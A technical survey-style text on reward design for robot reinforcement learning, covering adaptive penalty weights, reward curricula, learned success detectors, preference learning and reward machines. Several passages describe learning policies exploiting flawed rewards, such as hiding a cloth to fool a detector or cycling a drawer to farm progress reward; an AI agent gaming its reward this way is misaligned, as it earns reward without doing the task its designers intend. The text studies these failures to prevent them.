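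In the simulation by Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong, PDO let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees, and no safety margin they tried kept the robot within the limits throughout learning. ROGER avoids the delay because it recalculates its weights from recent readings. But it keeps no record of earlier violations, so it can't keep raising a penalty until it is strong enough, as a Lagrange multiplier can. A Lagrange multiplier is therefore better suited to a limit that has to hold on average, such as one on energy use, than to one the robot must never break, such as a tilt that would cause a fall.

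OL-AUX, a third adaptive method in the same comparison, changes a penalty's weight according to how the penalty and the main reward affect each other. It is designed to raise the main reward, not to enforce a limit, and the robot trained with it also tilted by about 20 degrees.

Limits can also be useful without adaptive weights. *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) replaces many penalty terms for legged robots with constraints, leaving a single reward coefficient to tune. Its experiments cover several robots, in simulation and in the real world. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong tested a similar fixed-weight penalty that rises only near the limit. Their simulated robot mostly stayed below 20 degrees of tilt but often exceeded the intended limit of 10.

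### Learning how much an extra reward is worth

Limits are of little use for extra rewards that are meant to guide the robot towards success, because the designer often doesn't know whether they help. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, let the program find out. The policy trains on

r_train = r + z(s, a)f(s, a)

where r is the task reward, f the extra reward and z its weight, which can depend on the state s and the action a. There are two levels of optimisation. At the lower level, the learning algorithm improves the policy on r_train. At the upper level, the program changes z so that the resulting policy earns more of r alone.

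The upper level has to work out how a change in z would affect the policy. One of the paper's three methods looks back at the last policy update. With a single weight for all situations, its rule simplifies to

z ← z + β(D · F)

F is the direction in which the extra reward pushed the policy's parameters in that update, D is the direction that would raise the task return, and β is a step size. If the two directions broadly agree, D · F is positive and the extra reward gets more weight; if they disagree, its weight falls and can become negative. Another method gives the policy the current weights as an input, and the third also tracks the effects of earlier updates.

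Hu and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that balances a pole. The task reward is −1 when the pole falls and zero otherwise. When they added an extra reward for pushing in the right direction, two of the methods raised its average weight from 1 to between 1.5 and 1.8. The researchers then reversed the extra reward so that it punished correct pushes. A learner that simply added it to the task reward did badly throughout. The two methods that look back at policy updates learned negative weights and balanced the pole for about 180 of 200 steps, close to what the same algorithm achieved without a harmful reward.

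In both of these tests, learning was faster with a single weight than with a separate weight for each situation. The single weight did worse when the extra reward was helpful with the pole leaning right and harmful with it leaning left. A designer should therefore start with one weight unless there is reason to expect the extra reward to help in some situations and harm in others.

All these experiments took place in simulation. The pole task needed 1.2 million training steps, or almost seven hours at 50 steps a second, not counting resets. The upper level also relies on r being correct. On a robot, r would come from a success detector, and the upper level would give more weight to any extra reward that leads to false positives. It would also learn nothing until r varied between attempts. The pole falls often at the start, so r varies, but a robot that has never lifted a block gets zero every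 time.

### Adding reward terms in stages

A reward curriculum starts with a simple reward and adds the rest later. The penalties that Jin and colleagues switched off early in their drone's training are one example. Freitag, Ceder and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions*, use two stages. First the robot trains on r_base, which contains only the terms that help it do the task. Then it trains on

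r = r_base + w r_aux

where r_aux covers how the robot should behave while doing the task.

In the main test, a simulated wheeled robot has to reach a goal among obstacles. It earns the base reward for arriving and for making progress along a planned path, and the auxiliary rewards for driving smoothly, keeping to a set speed and staying near the path. When the robot trained on all the rewards from the start with a large w, it often collected the auxiliary rewards without learning to reach the goal. When it trained in two stages, it reached the goal more often, especially at large w, though each setting had only four training runs.

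The program switches automatically once the policy's loss has stayed below a threshold for 20 steps in a row. The learning algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the return of an action, and adjust the policy to choose actions with high predicted returns. For TD3, one of the two algorithms used, the loss is minus the critic's average prediction for the policy's own actions, so a threshold of −50 requires an average predicted return above 50. In three simpler tasks, this worked at least as well as switching at a fixed time.

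The switch can happen too early if the critic's prediction is too high. The threshold also depends on the scale of the reward, so it still needs some tuning. Freitag and colleagues used −50 for one set of tasks and −10 or −20 for the wheeled robot.

On hardware, the first stage would be the risky one, because the robot would learn the task without any penalty for abrupt movements at a time when it explores the most. ROGER, by contrast, can raise its penalties from the first attempt. A designer could move safety terms into the base reward, but this might slow learning. Freitag and colleagues found that a collision penalty mainly hindered exploration in simulation, where a collision does no damage. They leave real-world tests to later work, and cite an earlier three-stage curriculum for simulated trucks that brought little benefit.

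### Holding the success rate steady

Some methods adjust the difficulty of the task instead of the weights. A robot has little left to learn if it always succeeds, and no success to learn from if it always fails. *DISCOVER* (Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) therefore selects practice goals so that the learner reaches about half of them.

The program scores each candidate goal g by

score(g) = αA(g) + (1 − α)B(g)

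A(g) is high if the learner can probably reach g, and B(g) is high if g seems close to the final goal. Both include a bonus for uncertainty. A higher α favours goals that the learner can reach. According to the text, α should rise when the learner reaches too few goals, which means

α ← α + 0.01(p* − p)

where p is the recent success rate and p* the target, with α kept between 0 and 1. The printed formula has p − p* instead. With that sign, a learner that failed too often would get harder goals, fail more often still and get even harder ones.

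At a success rate of 30%, the corrected rule raises α by 0.002 per attempt, so a change of 0.2 takes 100 attempts, or about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each. A larger step would be faster, but α would then change more with random variation in the results. When the true success rate is 50%, the rate measured over 20 attempts has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

The experiments by Diaz-Bone and colleagues ran in simulation, with exact knowledge of whether the learner had reached a goal. A designer could use the same kind of rule for a reward parameter, for example by shrinking the radius that counts as "on target" whenever more than half of recent attempts succeed. On a real robot, the rule depends on how accurately the detector recognizes success. Suppose it misses 10% of successes and reports success in 30% of failures. A measured success rate of 50% then corresponds to a true rate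 of 33%. If the detector reported more than half of the failures as successes, the measured rate would stay above 50%, and the program would keep making the task harder even if the robot never succeeded.

Measurement error is also why Bohlinger and colleagues could not use their curriculum of walking directions on the real robot.

| Method | What drives the change | What changes | Learning on a real robot in these studies |
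|---|---|---|---|
| ROGER | Measured tilt compared with its limit | Weights of speed and penalties | Yes, on a 60 kg quadruped |
| PDO (Lagrange multipliers) | How far the penalty is above or below its limit | Penalty weights | No |
| CRPO | Whether any limit is broken | Which term the policy trains on | No |
| Two-level optimisation (Hu and colleagues) | Effect on the task return | Weight of the extra reward | No |
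| Two-stage curriculum (Freitag and colleagues) | The critic's predicted return | Whether auxiliary terms count | No |
| Target success rate (Diaz-Bone and colleagues) | Share of recent goals reached | Difficulty of practice goals | No |

### Value estimates become outdated

Many learning algorithms estimate a value function, which predicts the return from each situation. Changing the reward makes these predictions wrong. If a robot earns 0.3 points per step for speed and γ is 0.99, the long-run value is 30. Lowering the weight of speed from 1 to 0.6875 reduces the true value to about 21, but the network still predicts 30. Until the network has relearned, the algorithm may treat a good action as bad because its return falls short of the outdated prediction.

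One remedy is to learn a separate value for each term and combine them with the current weights:

V = λ₀V₀ − λ₁V₁ − λ₂V₂

For a given policy, this is exact if the weights are the same at every step, so the program can change the weights without relearning the three values. It is only approximate if the weights vary within an attempt, as they do in ROGER. It does not work for thresholds and length scales, because changing them changes the terms themselves.

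A single change may do little harm. When Freitag and colleagues switched from the base reward to the full reward gradually, over 50,000 or 100,000 steps, the robot's success rate was nearly the same as with a sudden switch. They suggest that the sudden switch is harmless because the full reward includes the base reward, so the old predictions still point in roughly the right direction. The experiment did not test weights that change continually, which are a harder case.

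Changing the weights during training also makes the learning curve misleading. The total reward can rise because the program lowered a penalty, even if the robot behaves the same way. Freitag and colleagues therefore trained with different values of w but scored every policy with the same value. A robot's operator can do the same, or plot the speed and the tilt separately.

### Stored rewards become outdated

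Off-policy algorithms keep past experience in a replay buffer and train on it many times. This suits robots, whose data is hard to collect, but a reward stored as one number reflects the weights in use when it was recorded. Suppose the program stores a step with a speed of 0.3 m/s and a roll of 0.1 radians while the roll penalty has a weight of 0. The stored reward is 0.3. If the weight later rises to 2, the same step should earn 0.1, but the algorithm would keep learning from 0.3.

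The remedy is to store the reward terms separately and recompute the reward whenever the algorithm uses a stored step. Freitag and colleagues store both r_base and r, so all the data from the first stage remains useful in the second. When they instead emptied the buffer between stages, performance on the simpler tasks barely declined, but the wheeled robot's success rate dropped substantially.

If only the weights change, storing the reward terms is enough. If a threshold or length scale can change too, the program has to store the readings used to compute the terms, such as the measured distance. These are usually only a few numbers per step, which take far less storage than a camera image.

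Recomputing rewards for stored attempts can't recover events that the old reward prevented. Suppose attempts ended as soon as the cube was within 5 cm of its target, and the designer later reduces this to 2 cm. The stored attempts now stop at a point that no longer counts as success. The program should treat them as interrupted and use the value function to estimate the rest of the return. Otherwise the robot would learn that it can earn no more reward from 5 cm away.

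### Sensor errors that move the weights

A sensor error has a fixed influence on the reward when the weights are fixed, but an adaptive rule can increase that influence without anybody noticing. For example, if a Lagrange multiplier enforces a tilt limit of 2 degrees, but noise in the inertial unit keeps the average tilt reading at 3 degrees or more, the robot can never satisfy the limit, and the tilt penalty's weight rises at every update. Eventually the speed reward is negligible in comparison, and the robot stands as still as it can. ROGER reaches a similar result sooner, because the speed reward's weight drops to zero as soon as the tilt estimate exceeds the limit.

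If the error goes the other way, and a loose camera mount makes the measured tilt too small, both rules lower the penalty and the robot learns to walk faster than it safely can. Two-level optimisation and success-rate rules can go wrong in the same way, by favouring whichever parameter values make the success detector report more successes.

The designer can record the sensor while the robot stands still and set each limit well above that reading. Every weight should have an upper and a lower bound, so that a faulty sensor can't remove a term or make it dominate the reward. An alarm is useful when a weight stays at one of its bounds for many updates, because this often means that the limit is impossible to meet or the sensor is wrong. Where possible, the signal that changes the weights should come from a different sensor than the reward, so that one fault does not corrupt both.

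## Learning to recognise success and progress from data

Almost every reward so far has been a formula over readings or estimates, even where a program adjusted the numbers in it. Nobody can write such a formula for "the cloth is folded". Images of folded cloths share no particular brightness values, because each cloth lies in a different place, with different wrinkles and in different light. But a person can tell at a glance whether a cloth is folded, so the designer can collect people's judgements and train a model to reproduce them.

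### Training a success detector

The usual detector is a neural network that takes a camera image o and returns a number D(o) between 0 and 1, which should be high for images of success. Training it and using it as a reward takes six steps:

1. Record images of folded cloths with the camera the robot will use, in many positions and kinds of light, with the arm sometimes in view.
2. Record images of cloths that are flat, crumpled, half folded or partly hidden.
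3. Have a person label each image y, with 1 for folded and 0 for anything else.
4. Adjust the network to reduce the average loss, −y log D(o) − (1 − y) log(1 − D(o)).
5. Choose a threshold for D(o), using attempts that played no part in the training.
6. During reinforcement learning, run the network on every new image. Once D(o) exceeds the threshold, pay a reward of 1 and end the attempt.

For an image of a folded cloth, the loss is 0.11 if the network returns 0.9 and 2.3 if it returns 0.1, so the loss penalises confident mistakes most. Step 5 needs whole attempts because neighbouring frames of one video are nearly identical, and a network trained on one frame will score misleadingly well on the next. HIL-SERL uses classifiers of this general kind.

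The classifier's output is a probability of success only if successes are as common as they were in the training images. Suppose half of the training images showed folded cloths. At that rate, an output of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that the cloth is folded. Early in reinforcement learning, perhaps one image in 1,000 shows a folded cloth. The same output then means odds of 9 to 999, a chance below 1%. A threshold that worked well on the labelled images can therefore produce mostly false positives in the first hours on the robot.

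Some designers use D(o) itself as the reward at every step, hoping that it will rise as the robot gets closer to success. Training does not guarantee this. The half-folded cloth and the crumpled one were both labelled 0, so the network was not trained to rank one above the other.

### When the robot leaves the training data

Training constrains the network's output only for images like the labelled ones. If every folded cloth in the training set appeared as a small patch of blue and every unfolded one as a large patch, the network may have learned to measure the blue area. That rule works on the labelled images, but a learning robot will sooner or later bunch the cloth into a heap, push half of it over the edge of the table or rest its arm on top of it. All three reduce the visible blue area and are easier than folding, so the robot learns to do them instead.

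A fixed detector tends to get worse during training because the policy supplies the images and learns to produce whichever ones score highest.

Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, using a simulated arm, two drawers and three boxes. For one of their comparison methods, they trained a network on 350 recorded trajectories to predict the reward for each task directly, then trained a policy on the predicted rewards. The policy earned high rewards according to the network, but its average score under the simulator's exact rules was zero on all three tasks.

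### The robot's own failures as negative examples

The obvious remedy is to add the robot's images to the training set as negatives after every few attempts and retrain the detector. If the robot has learned to push the cloth off the table, those images now count as failures and stop earning a reward.

A person can do the labelling, but a cheaper version needs nobody. The program counts all of the robot's images as failures and only the person's original images as successes. This is wrong whenever the robot succeeds, yet it can still work. If each training batch contains equal numbers of both kinds, a perfectly trained detector returns

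D(o) = p_E(o) / (p_E(o) + p_R(o))

where p_E(o) is how common the image o is among the person's examples and p_R(o) how common it is among the robot's images. A cloth on the floor never appears in the examples, so D is 0. If the robot eventually produces the same images as the examples, equally often, D is 0.5 for all of them. Success still scores higher than failure, though by a smaller margin than before.

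The scores depend on whether each training batch contains equal numbers of examples and robot images. Suppose there are 200 examples and 20,000 images from the robot, and 30% of the robot's images show a folded cloth. If the program trains on all of them without balancing the batches, an image of success gets a score of only 200/6,200, or 3%, which is far below a threshold of 0.5. With equal batches, it gets 1/1.3, or 77%. Both figures assume that the robot's successes look as varied as the examples.

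The robot's images of success seldom have the same mix of outcomes as the examples, because a robot that has found one good way to fold will put the cloth in nearly the same spot every time. If images of the cloth in that spot are ten times as common among the robot's images as among the examples, the detector's output D falls to 1/11, or about 9%, and the robot can earn more reward by folding the cloth somewhere else. The designer can avoid this by freezing the detector once the robot succeeds regularly, or by having a person label the highest-scoring images from then on.

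The detector can also learn any other difference between the two sets of images. If the person took the success examples without the arm in view, the robot can raise its score by moving its arm out of the picture. Negative examples don't help when success and failure look the same. If a bunched cloth looks like a folded one from above, the same image will appear with both labels, and only another viewpoint or sensor can distinguish the two.

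Retraining also makes stored rewards outdated, and to recompute them an off-policy algorithm has to keep the images themselves.

### What people can supply

| Human input | What the program learns from it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One goal image | How far the present image is from the goal image | Incidental details count as much as the task |
| Images of success | Which images resemble success | Needs the robot's images as negatives |
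| Labels for success and failure | Where the boundary lies | Somebody has to keep labelling as behaviour changes |
| Ratings | How good an attempt was | Noisy, and people use the scale differently |
| Comparisons | Which of two attempts was better | At most one bit of information per answer |

A goal image is the quickest to make, but raw pixels are a poor measure of distance. Suppose a dark cube covers 8 by 8 pixels on a light table, and the reward is minus the number of pixels that differ from the goal image. When the cube is 4 pixels to one side of its target, 64 pixels differ. At any distance of 8 pixels or more, 128 differ, so the reward gives no guidance until the cube overlaps its target. An arm that covers 600 pixels can change up to 1,200 by being in the wrong place, so matching the arm's pose can affect the reward about nine times as much as placing the cube. Comparing learned features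 instead of pixels can help, provided that the features describe the cube.

### Ratings

People can often judge an attempt that they could neither demonstrate nor describe. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used such judgements to teach a real robot hand with five fingers and 15 joints to grasp a small cardboard box full of metal bars. The hand had no camera and no information about the box. A person watched some of the grasps and rated them between −1,000 and 1,000.

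The program has to predict the ratings of grasps that nobody has rated. It describes each grasp by the forces at the fingertips, which it calculates from the torques in the joints, and fits a Gaussian process to the ratings, which gives both a prediction and its uncertainty. With a single rated grasp, ratings rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and a prior variance of 1, the formulas are

prediction = kR/(1 + β)

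variance = 1 − k²/(1 + β)

R is the rating, β is the variance of the noise in people's ratings, and k is the similarity of the two grasps, which falls from 1 towards 0 as their fingertip forces differ more.

The robot asks for a rating only if it is likely to be useful. A search rule picks the most promising grasp so far. The robot then repeats that grasp for the person to rate if nobody has rated it yet and the standard deviation of the prediction is more than λ times that of the rating noise. On hardware, λ was 3. For example, if β = 0.1 and the first grasp is rated 1, the prediction for a second grasp with the same forces is 0.91 and the ratio of the standard deviations is 0.95, so the robot does not ask. For a grasp with k = 0.135, the prediction is 0.12 and the ratio is 3.1, so it asks.

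In each of three trials of 150 grasps, the robot learned to lift the box without tilting it, asking for 6, 12 and 27 ratings respectively. The third trial needed the most ratings because a thumb joint broke after about 80 grasps. The old grasp no longer worked, so the robot found another, and the model's uncertainty rose because the fingertip forces were new. A fixed detector trained on the first grasp would not have alerted the robot to this change.

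Daniel and colleagues also wrote a reward by hand from the same forces, aiming for a certain total force. With it, the robot learned to lift the box reliably in two of three trials, but not to keep it level. In another single trial, the hand learned to grasp a wooden pestle using the model from the first box, with no new ratings. The results rest on very few trials and depend on fingertip forces summarising a grasp well, and nobody has an equally short list of numbers for a task such as folding cloth.

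### Comparisons and features nobody attended to

Choosing the better of two attempts is easier than rating either of them, but each comparison carries at most one bit of information. Daniel and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people could transmit 1.6 to 3.9 bits about a single quantity, enough to distinguish 3 to 15 levels. They concede that people are better at relative judgements than absolute ones, and they model the extra noise in ratings.

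The standard model of a comparison assumes that people usually choose the attempt with the higher reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R_A − R_B)))

If R is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance to a laptop and the tilt of a cup, each answer makes some weights more plausible and others less. The program chooses the pair whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about the weights.

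The program often starts from demonstrations, which show some of a person's preferences better than others. Someone teaching a robot to carry coffee may keep it well away from the laptop but forget about the person at the table. If the program takes these demonstrations at face value, it infers with some confidence that distance to people does not matter, and then wastes its first questions correcting this error.

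*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) sorts the features into well-taught, neglected and irrelevant ones before the program asks any questions. An earlier method by the same researchers uses the variation in the demonstrations to detect which features the person attended to, and a language model filters out features unrelated to the task, such as the distance to an apple. The program keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it had inferred about the neglected ones, and assumes weights near zero for the irrelevant ones. Most of the uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the usual rule for choosing questions picks pairs that differ in those.

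With each question, the robot also explains what it is unsure about and asks the user to focus on that. In simulation with a seven-joint arm, the new starting point alone improved results by up to 30.8% over the standard method when there were few questions. In a study with real users, the starting point and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and they worked better together.

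The explanations rest on the strong assumption that a user asked to look only at the distance to people will ignore everything else. Suppose attempt A scores 2 points better than attempt B on distance but loses 3 points for spilling coffee. A user who does as asked has an 88% probability of preferring A, but for one who can't overlook the spill the probability is only 27%. The program then learns from the second user's answers that closeness to people is good. Showing pairs of attempts that differ only in the feature in question would remove this risk, where the robot can produce them.

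The method also needs the features as numbers, which on a real robot would come from sensors. A preference learned with exact distances will work only as well as the robot can later measure those distances.

### General vision-language models

A detector for folded cloths does not work for drawers, but a vision-language model takes both images and text, so it can judge many tasks from their descriptions. The designer can ask the model a yes-or-no question about the latest image, or train it to estimate progress as a number from 0 to 1.

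Progress models can learn from ordinary videos of successful attempts. A common method labels each frame with its position in the video, so a frame four seconds into a ten-second video gets 0.4. These labels are easy to produce but crude. If the demonstrators tended to pause before touching the cloth, the model learns to count waiting as progress. Successful videos also never show a gripper closing on nothing and continuing the movement, so a model trained only on successes may not learn to give this a low score. Failed attempts and videos paired with the wrong description can supply the missing negative examples.

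Other models compare two images and estimate the change in progress between them. The reward is then a progress term, but its errors may not cancel when the robot undoes a step. If the model gives +0.2 for closing the drawer halfway and −0.1 for opening it again, the robot gains 0.1 every time it goes back and forth. Estimating progress for each image separately and subtracting the two values avoids this, because the total then returns to its earlier value whenever the robot returns to the same image.

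VLAC uses a progress model of this kind on real robots, but Li and colleagues write that vision-language rewards usually don't use the way a task breaks down into parts, and tend to fail on complex or unfamiliar tasks. They base this claim on earlier work and did not include a general vision-language model in their own comparison.

A model's accuracy on recorded robot videos is weak evidence that it will stay reliable once a robot learns from it, just as a detector's error rates before training are. Large training sets make misjudged images rarer, but the robot still has an incentive to find them.

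### Reward machines

The reward for "Fetch coffee and take it to the office" depends on what the robot has already done. Even if the robot can detect the coffee machine and the office well, an image of the office doesn't show whether it went to the machine first.

A reward machine, the kind of flowchart used in the gold-digging task, keeps track of this. It has a starting stage, a stage for success and often one for failure, and each arrow between stages has an event that triggers it and a reward. For the coffee task, with decorations that the robot must not touch, the diagram amounts to this:

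| Present stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Coffee machine | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Office | Done | 1 |
| Start or has coffee | Decoration | Failed | −1 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged. The policy receives the current stage along with the observation, because at the same spot in the corridor the robot should turn one way before it has the coffee and the other way afterwards. All the experiments with reward machines described below ran in simulation.

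Camacho, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Machines for Vision-Based Robotic Manipulation*, built such diagrams for an arm that picks up and stacks blocks under an overhead camera. Detectors report facts such as "red block in the gripper", and each combination of facts that occurs in a set of demonstrations becomes a stage. If n is the smallest number of arrows from a stage to the goal, the stage has a value of γⁿ, and the reward for a step is

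r = γ · (value of the next stage) − (value of the present stage)

A step towards the goal earns zero, and anything else loses points. Suppose γ = 0.7 and a robot is holding one block that it only has to put on the other, so it is one arrow from the goal. Placing the block correctly earns 0.7 · 1 − 0.7 = 0. Keeping hold of it loses 0.21, and putting it back on the table loses 0.36.

The stage also mattered as an input. In stacking two blocks, a learner with this reward but no information about the stage still did badly. It gave similar scores to picking and placing, although the image contained everything needed to choose between them. In longer tasks, the full method needed about a sixth of the training steps of a learner with only the shaped reward. Camacho and colleagues wrote the detectors by hand, but they expect that simple force sensors and trained image networks could replace them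 on a real robot.

### One false event

Replacing exact detectors with trained ones introduces errors with lasting effects. An ordinary success detector that misjudges one image produces one wrong reward. In the coffee task, a single false report of "coffee machine" moves the diagram to "has coffee", and no arrow leads back. The robot then goes straight to the office, earns the full reward and learns to skip the coffee. The false report also misleads the policy by giving it the wrong stage. If the detector instead misses the coffee machine, the robot fetches the coffee, arrives at the office and receives no reward.

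As with a distance threshold, a false report becomes more likely the longer the attempt lasts, and here a single false report is enough.

The program can recover from a false detection if it keeps a probability for each stage instead of a single current stage. Suppose a detector reports a held cup in 90% of cases where the robot has one, and in 10% of cases where it doesn't. Before any detection, the program gives "has coffee" a probability of 0.1, or odds of 1 to 9. A detection is nine times as likely with a cup as without, so the program multiplies the odds by 9, which makes them 1 to 1, a probability of 0.5. A second, independent detection makes them 9 to 1, a probability of 0.9. If the second reading is negative instead, the program divides the odds by 9 and the probability returns to 0.1.

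The reward can then follow the probabilities. With a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, Parac and Nodari prove that the expected reward for a step is

r = (change in the probability of "done") − (change in the probability of "failed")

These changes telescope like a progress term, so fluctuations between the first and last estimates add nothing to the robot's total reward. The robot still gains reward if it can make the last estimate too optimistic.

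### Prob-IRM

*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) introduced Prob-IRM, which removes the need to draw the diagram by hand. It learns the diagram from noisy event reports while the robot learns the task. The first version worked in grid worlds and did about as well as methods given handwritten diagrams. The 2026 extension by Parać and Nodari uses neural networks for the policy, which allows continuous movement.

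Prob-IRM starts with an empty diagram and records how probable each event was at each step of every attempt. To make these records usable by a logic program, it samples ten definite versions of each attempt, so that an event with a probability of 0.8 occurs in about eight of them. The logic program then looks for a small diagram that explains most of these versions. It may leave unlikely ones unexplained, but incurs a penalty for doing so. When the stage probabilities at the end of recent attempts differ too much from how those attempts ended, the program draws a new diagram and the policy starts from scratch.

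Prob-IRM still needs a reliable success signal, because it requires the true outcome of every attempt (success, failure or neither). Parac and Nodari suggest that a human supervisor could provide it. One judgement per attempt is much easier to get than a correct label for every event.

They tested three noise levels, which they call sensor confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. Sensor confidence is the probability that a reported event really happened. It can be much lower than the share of steps on which the detector is right, because on most steps nothing happens. In the paper's example grid, two of 108 cells have a coffee machine, so the detector has to be right on 99.5% of steps for 80% of its reports to be right. With the detector from the cup example, which has 90% hits and 10% false alarms, only about 15% of reports would be right.

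The comparison methods were ISA, which learns a diagram but assumes every report is correct, and a recurrent network with no diagram. The paper presents the results as learning curves, without a table of final scores.

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee, then office | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Never reliable |
| Coffee and mail, then office | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Failed |
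| Visit four places in order | Solved at 1.0 and 0.9, worse at 0.8 | Good only without noise | Failed |
| Touch three moving balls in order | Solved at all levels | Good only without noise | Much slower |
| Touch three balls, order partly free | Solved at all levels | Worse with noise | Slower, but solved |
| Touch four moving balls in order | Solved at all levels | Failed even without noise | Failed |

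The first three tasks take place on a grid and the others in a continuous world with twelve moving balls. In most of them, Prob-IRM's final performance was close to that of a learner given a handwritten diagram, but it took longer because it had to find the diagram first. ISA failed on the last task mainly because its logic program ran out of time, rather than because of noise.

In these experiments only the detector for the first event was noisy, except in the mail task, where the first two were. When all three detectors in the coffee task were noisy, Prob-IRM did better than the handwritten diagram. At every step there was a small probability that the robot had jumped straight from "start" to "done", and with the handwritten diagram this built up until the program ended attempts too early. It built up more slowly with the learned diagram.

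Longer tasks are harder. At a confidence of 0.8, Prob-IRM handled up to three places in a row, did worse with four and mostly failed with five. If each report is right with a probability of 0.8, a record of five events is entirely correct only 33% of the time, so the logic program has few error-free examples to learn from.

The test closest to a robot's conditions replaced the artificial noise with trained classifiers. Their average F1 score, which combines missed events and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged by event from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Neither Prob-IRM nor the handwritten diagram performed well, but the gap between them was small, so the main difficulty was evidently the classifiers rather than learning the diagram.

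Prob-IRM also shares a weakness with the robot that dug for gold in the same cell. In Parac and Nodari's example, a robot keeps bumping into a wall beside the coffee machine and receives the same report three times. The probability of "has coffee" rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96, because the program treats each report as another chance that the event occurred. If the three reports are one report repeated, the probability should stay at 0.65. If they were independent readings of the same cell, the second would raise it to 0.99, and a negative second reading should lower it to 0.02. Prob-IRM's rule cannot lower it, because the diagram has no arrow back to the start.

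They report little practical effect in their experiments. This is plausible at a confidence of 0.8, because one report already settles most of the question and the robot gains little by repeating it. In the gold task, a single dig gave a probability of only 30%, so the incentive to repeat it was much stronger.

### Training detectors for small events

With a diagram, people also label examples of each event rather than of the whole task, and the same events can serve many tasks. *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, the study in which a directly learned reward failed on the drawers and boxes, takes this approach. Li and colleagues train a detector for every event, write each task as a reward machine over those events, and let a policy learn from rewards the program computes itself.

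Events such as "the green box is lifted" almost never happen by accident, so the policy needs guidance before the first one occurs. The program learns from the same recordings how close the robot is to making each event true, and how close it is to making it false. It estimates "A and B" as the smaller of the two events' values, and "A or B" as the larger. If the estimate is 0.6 for an open drawer and 0.2 for a lifted box, it is 0.2 for both together. These rules are approximate, because two events can each be easy to achieve separately but impossible to achieve at the same time.

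In the first test environment, a grid with coloured shapes that the learner saw as images, the recordings were 5,000 trajectories of random movement. In the second, Li and colleagues steered the simulated arm themselves for 350 trajectories, and never touched more than one box in any of them. The scores are averages over five training runs, computed from the simulator's exact events:

| Task | Full method | Reward predicted directly | Imitation of successes | Full method without guidance |
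|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid: three shapes in order | 1.00 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| Grid: the same, repeated | 5.36 | 0 | 0.04 | 4.68 |
| Grid: six objects, partly ordered | 0.94 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Grid: three colours, avoiding triangles | 1.00 | −0.14 | −0.85 | 0.23 |
| Arm: hold the red box up | 1,538 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm: pick up three boxes in order | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arm: find the green box and lift it | 0.61 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

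The comparison on the three boxes is unfair to the direct method, because the recordings contained no successes for it to learn from. The red box is a fairer test because the recordings included people holding it up, for as many as 736 points in one trajectory. The arm still learned nothing useful from the directly predicted reward. The guidance was as necessary as the diagram, because the full method scored zero on every task with the arm without it.

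The labels came from a handwritten program with access to the simulator, so they contained no mistakes. For a real arm, people would have to label the events in each recording, and they would sometimes disagree about when a box counts as lifted. The method also turns each detector's output into a yes or no before it reaches the diagram, so a false event fully affects all later rewards. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a robot could still exploit a badly learned event. A natural next step would be to pass the detectors' probabilities to the stages, as Prob-IRM does, provided the program also allows for errors that persist from one image to the next.

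## Checking that the reward measures the task

Whether the reward comes from a handwritten formula or a trained detector, someone other than the designer should look for behaviour that earns reward without doing the task, first in recordings, then while the robot learns, and again after it has finished learning.

### Before training

1. Run the policy that training will start from, and record every sensor the reward uses. If the policy never succeeds, add some successes by remote control.
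2. Stage near misses, such as a cube just beside its target or a gripper closed next to the block.
3. Have a person judge each attempt without seeing the reward and note how each failure went wrong.
4. Compute the reward on all the recordings and list every pair in which the worse attempt earned more.
5. Disturb one sensor at a time: cover the camera, press on the touch sensor, switch off the lights. The reward may fall but should not rise.
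6. Ask a colleague to drive the robot by remote control and collect as much reward as possible without doing the task.

Near misses are a useful test of a detector because a robot that does nothing is easy to reject. *RoboReward* (2026) reports the grades, from 1 to 5, that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics, gave to videos of real robots. The model gave a 5 to an attempt that ended with a toy monkey held above a towel, not clearly placed on it, and only a 2 to a robot that had pulled a drawer open as instructed. Watching replays of a few graded attempts would expose both errors.

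Tests of the reward should disturb each sensor separately. Ibarz and colleagues describe a grasping system that judged success from the gripper's encoder and a comparison of camera images. A tester could jam the fingers open with nothing between them, then, in a separate test, move an object the gripper never touched so that the images differ. Ibarz and colleagues also found that their laboratory's ceiling lights switched off automatically for part of the night, which left very dark images in the data. The reward for a robot that works day and night should therefore pass the same tests in the dark.

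### Rare successes

Suppose a detector accepts 95% of successes and 5% of failures. On a test set with equal numbers of both, it is 95% accurate. But at the start of training, perhaps only 2% of attempts succeed. Out of 1,000 attempts, the detector would then accept 19 of the 20 successes and 49 of the 980 failures, so only 19 of the 68 rewarded attempts, or 28%, would be successes.

| Attempts that succeed | Rewarded attempts that are real successes |
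|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% |
| 2% | 28% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 50% | 95% |

The harm depends on which failures the detector accepts. If it accepts 5% of each kind of failure, the robot only learns more slowly. But all 49 false positives could come from one behaviour, such as closing the gripper between the camera and the block. That behaviour would then earn a reward of 1 every time, slightly more than a real success earns on average, and the untrained robot does it more than twice as often as it succeeds.

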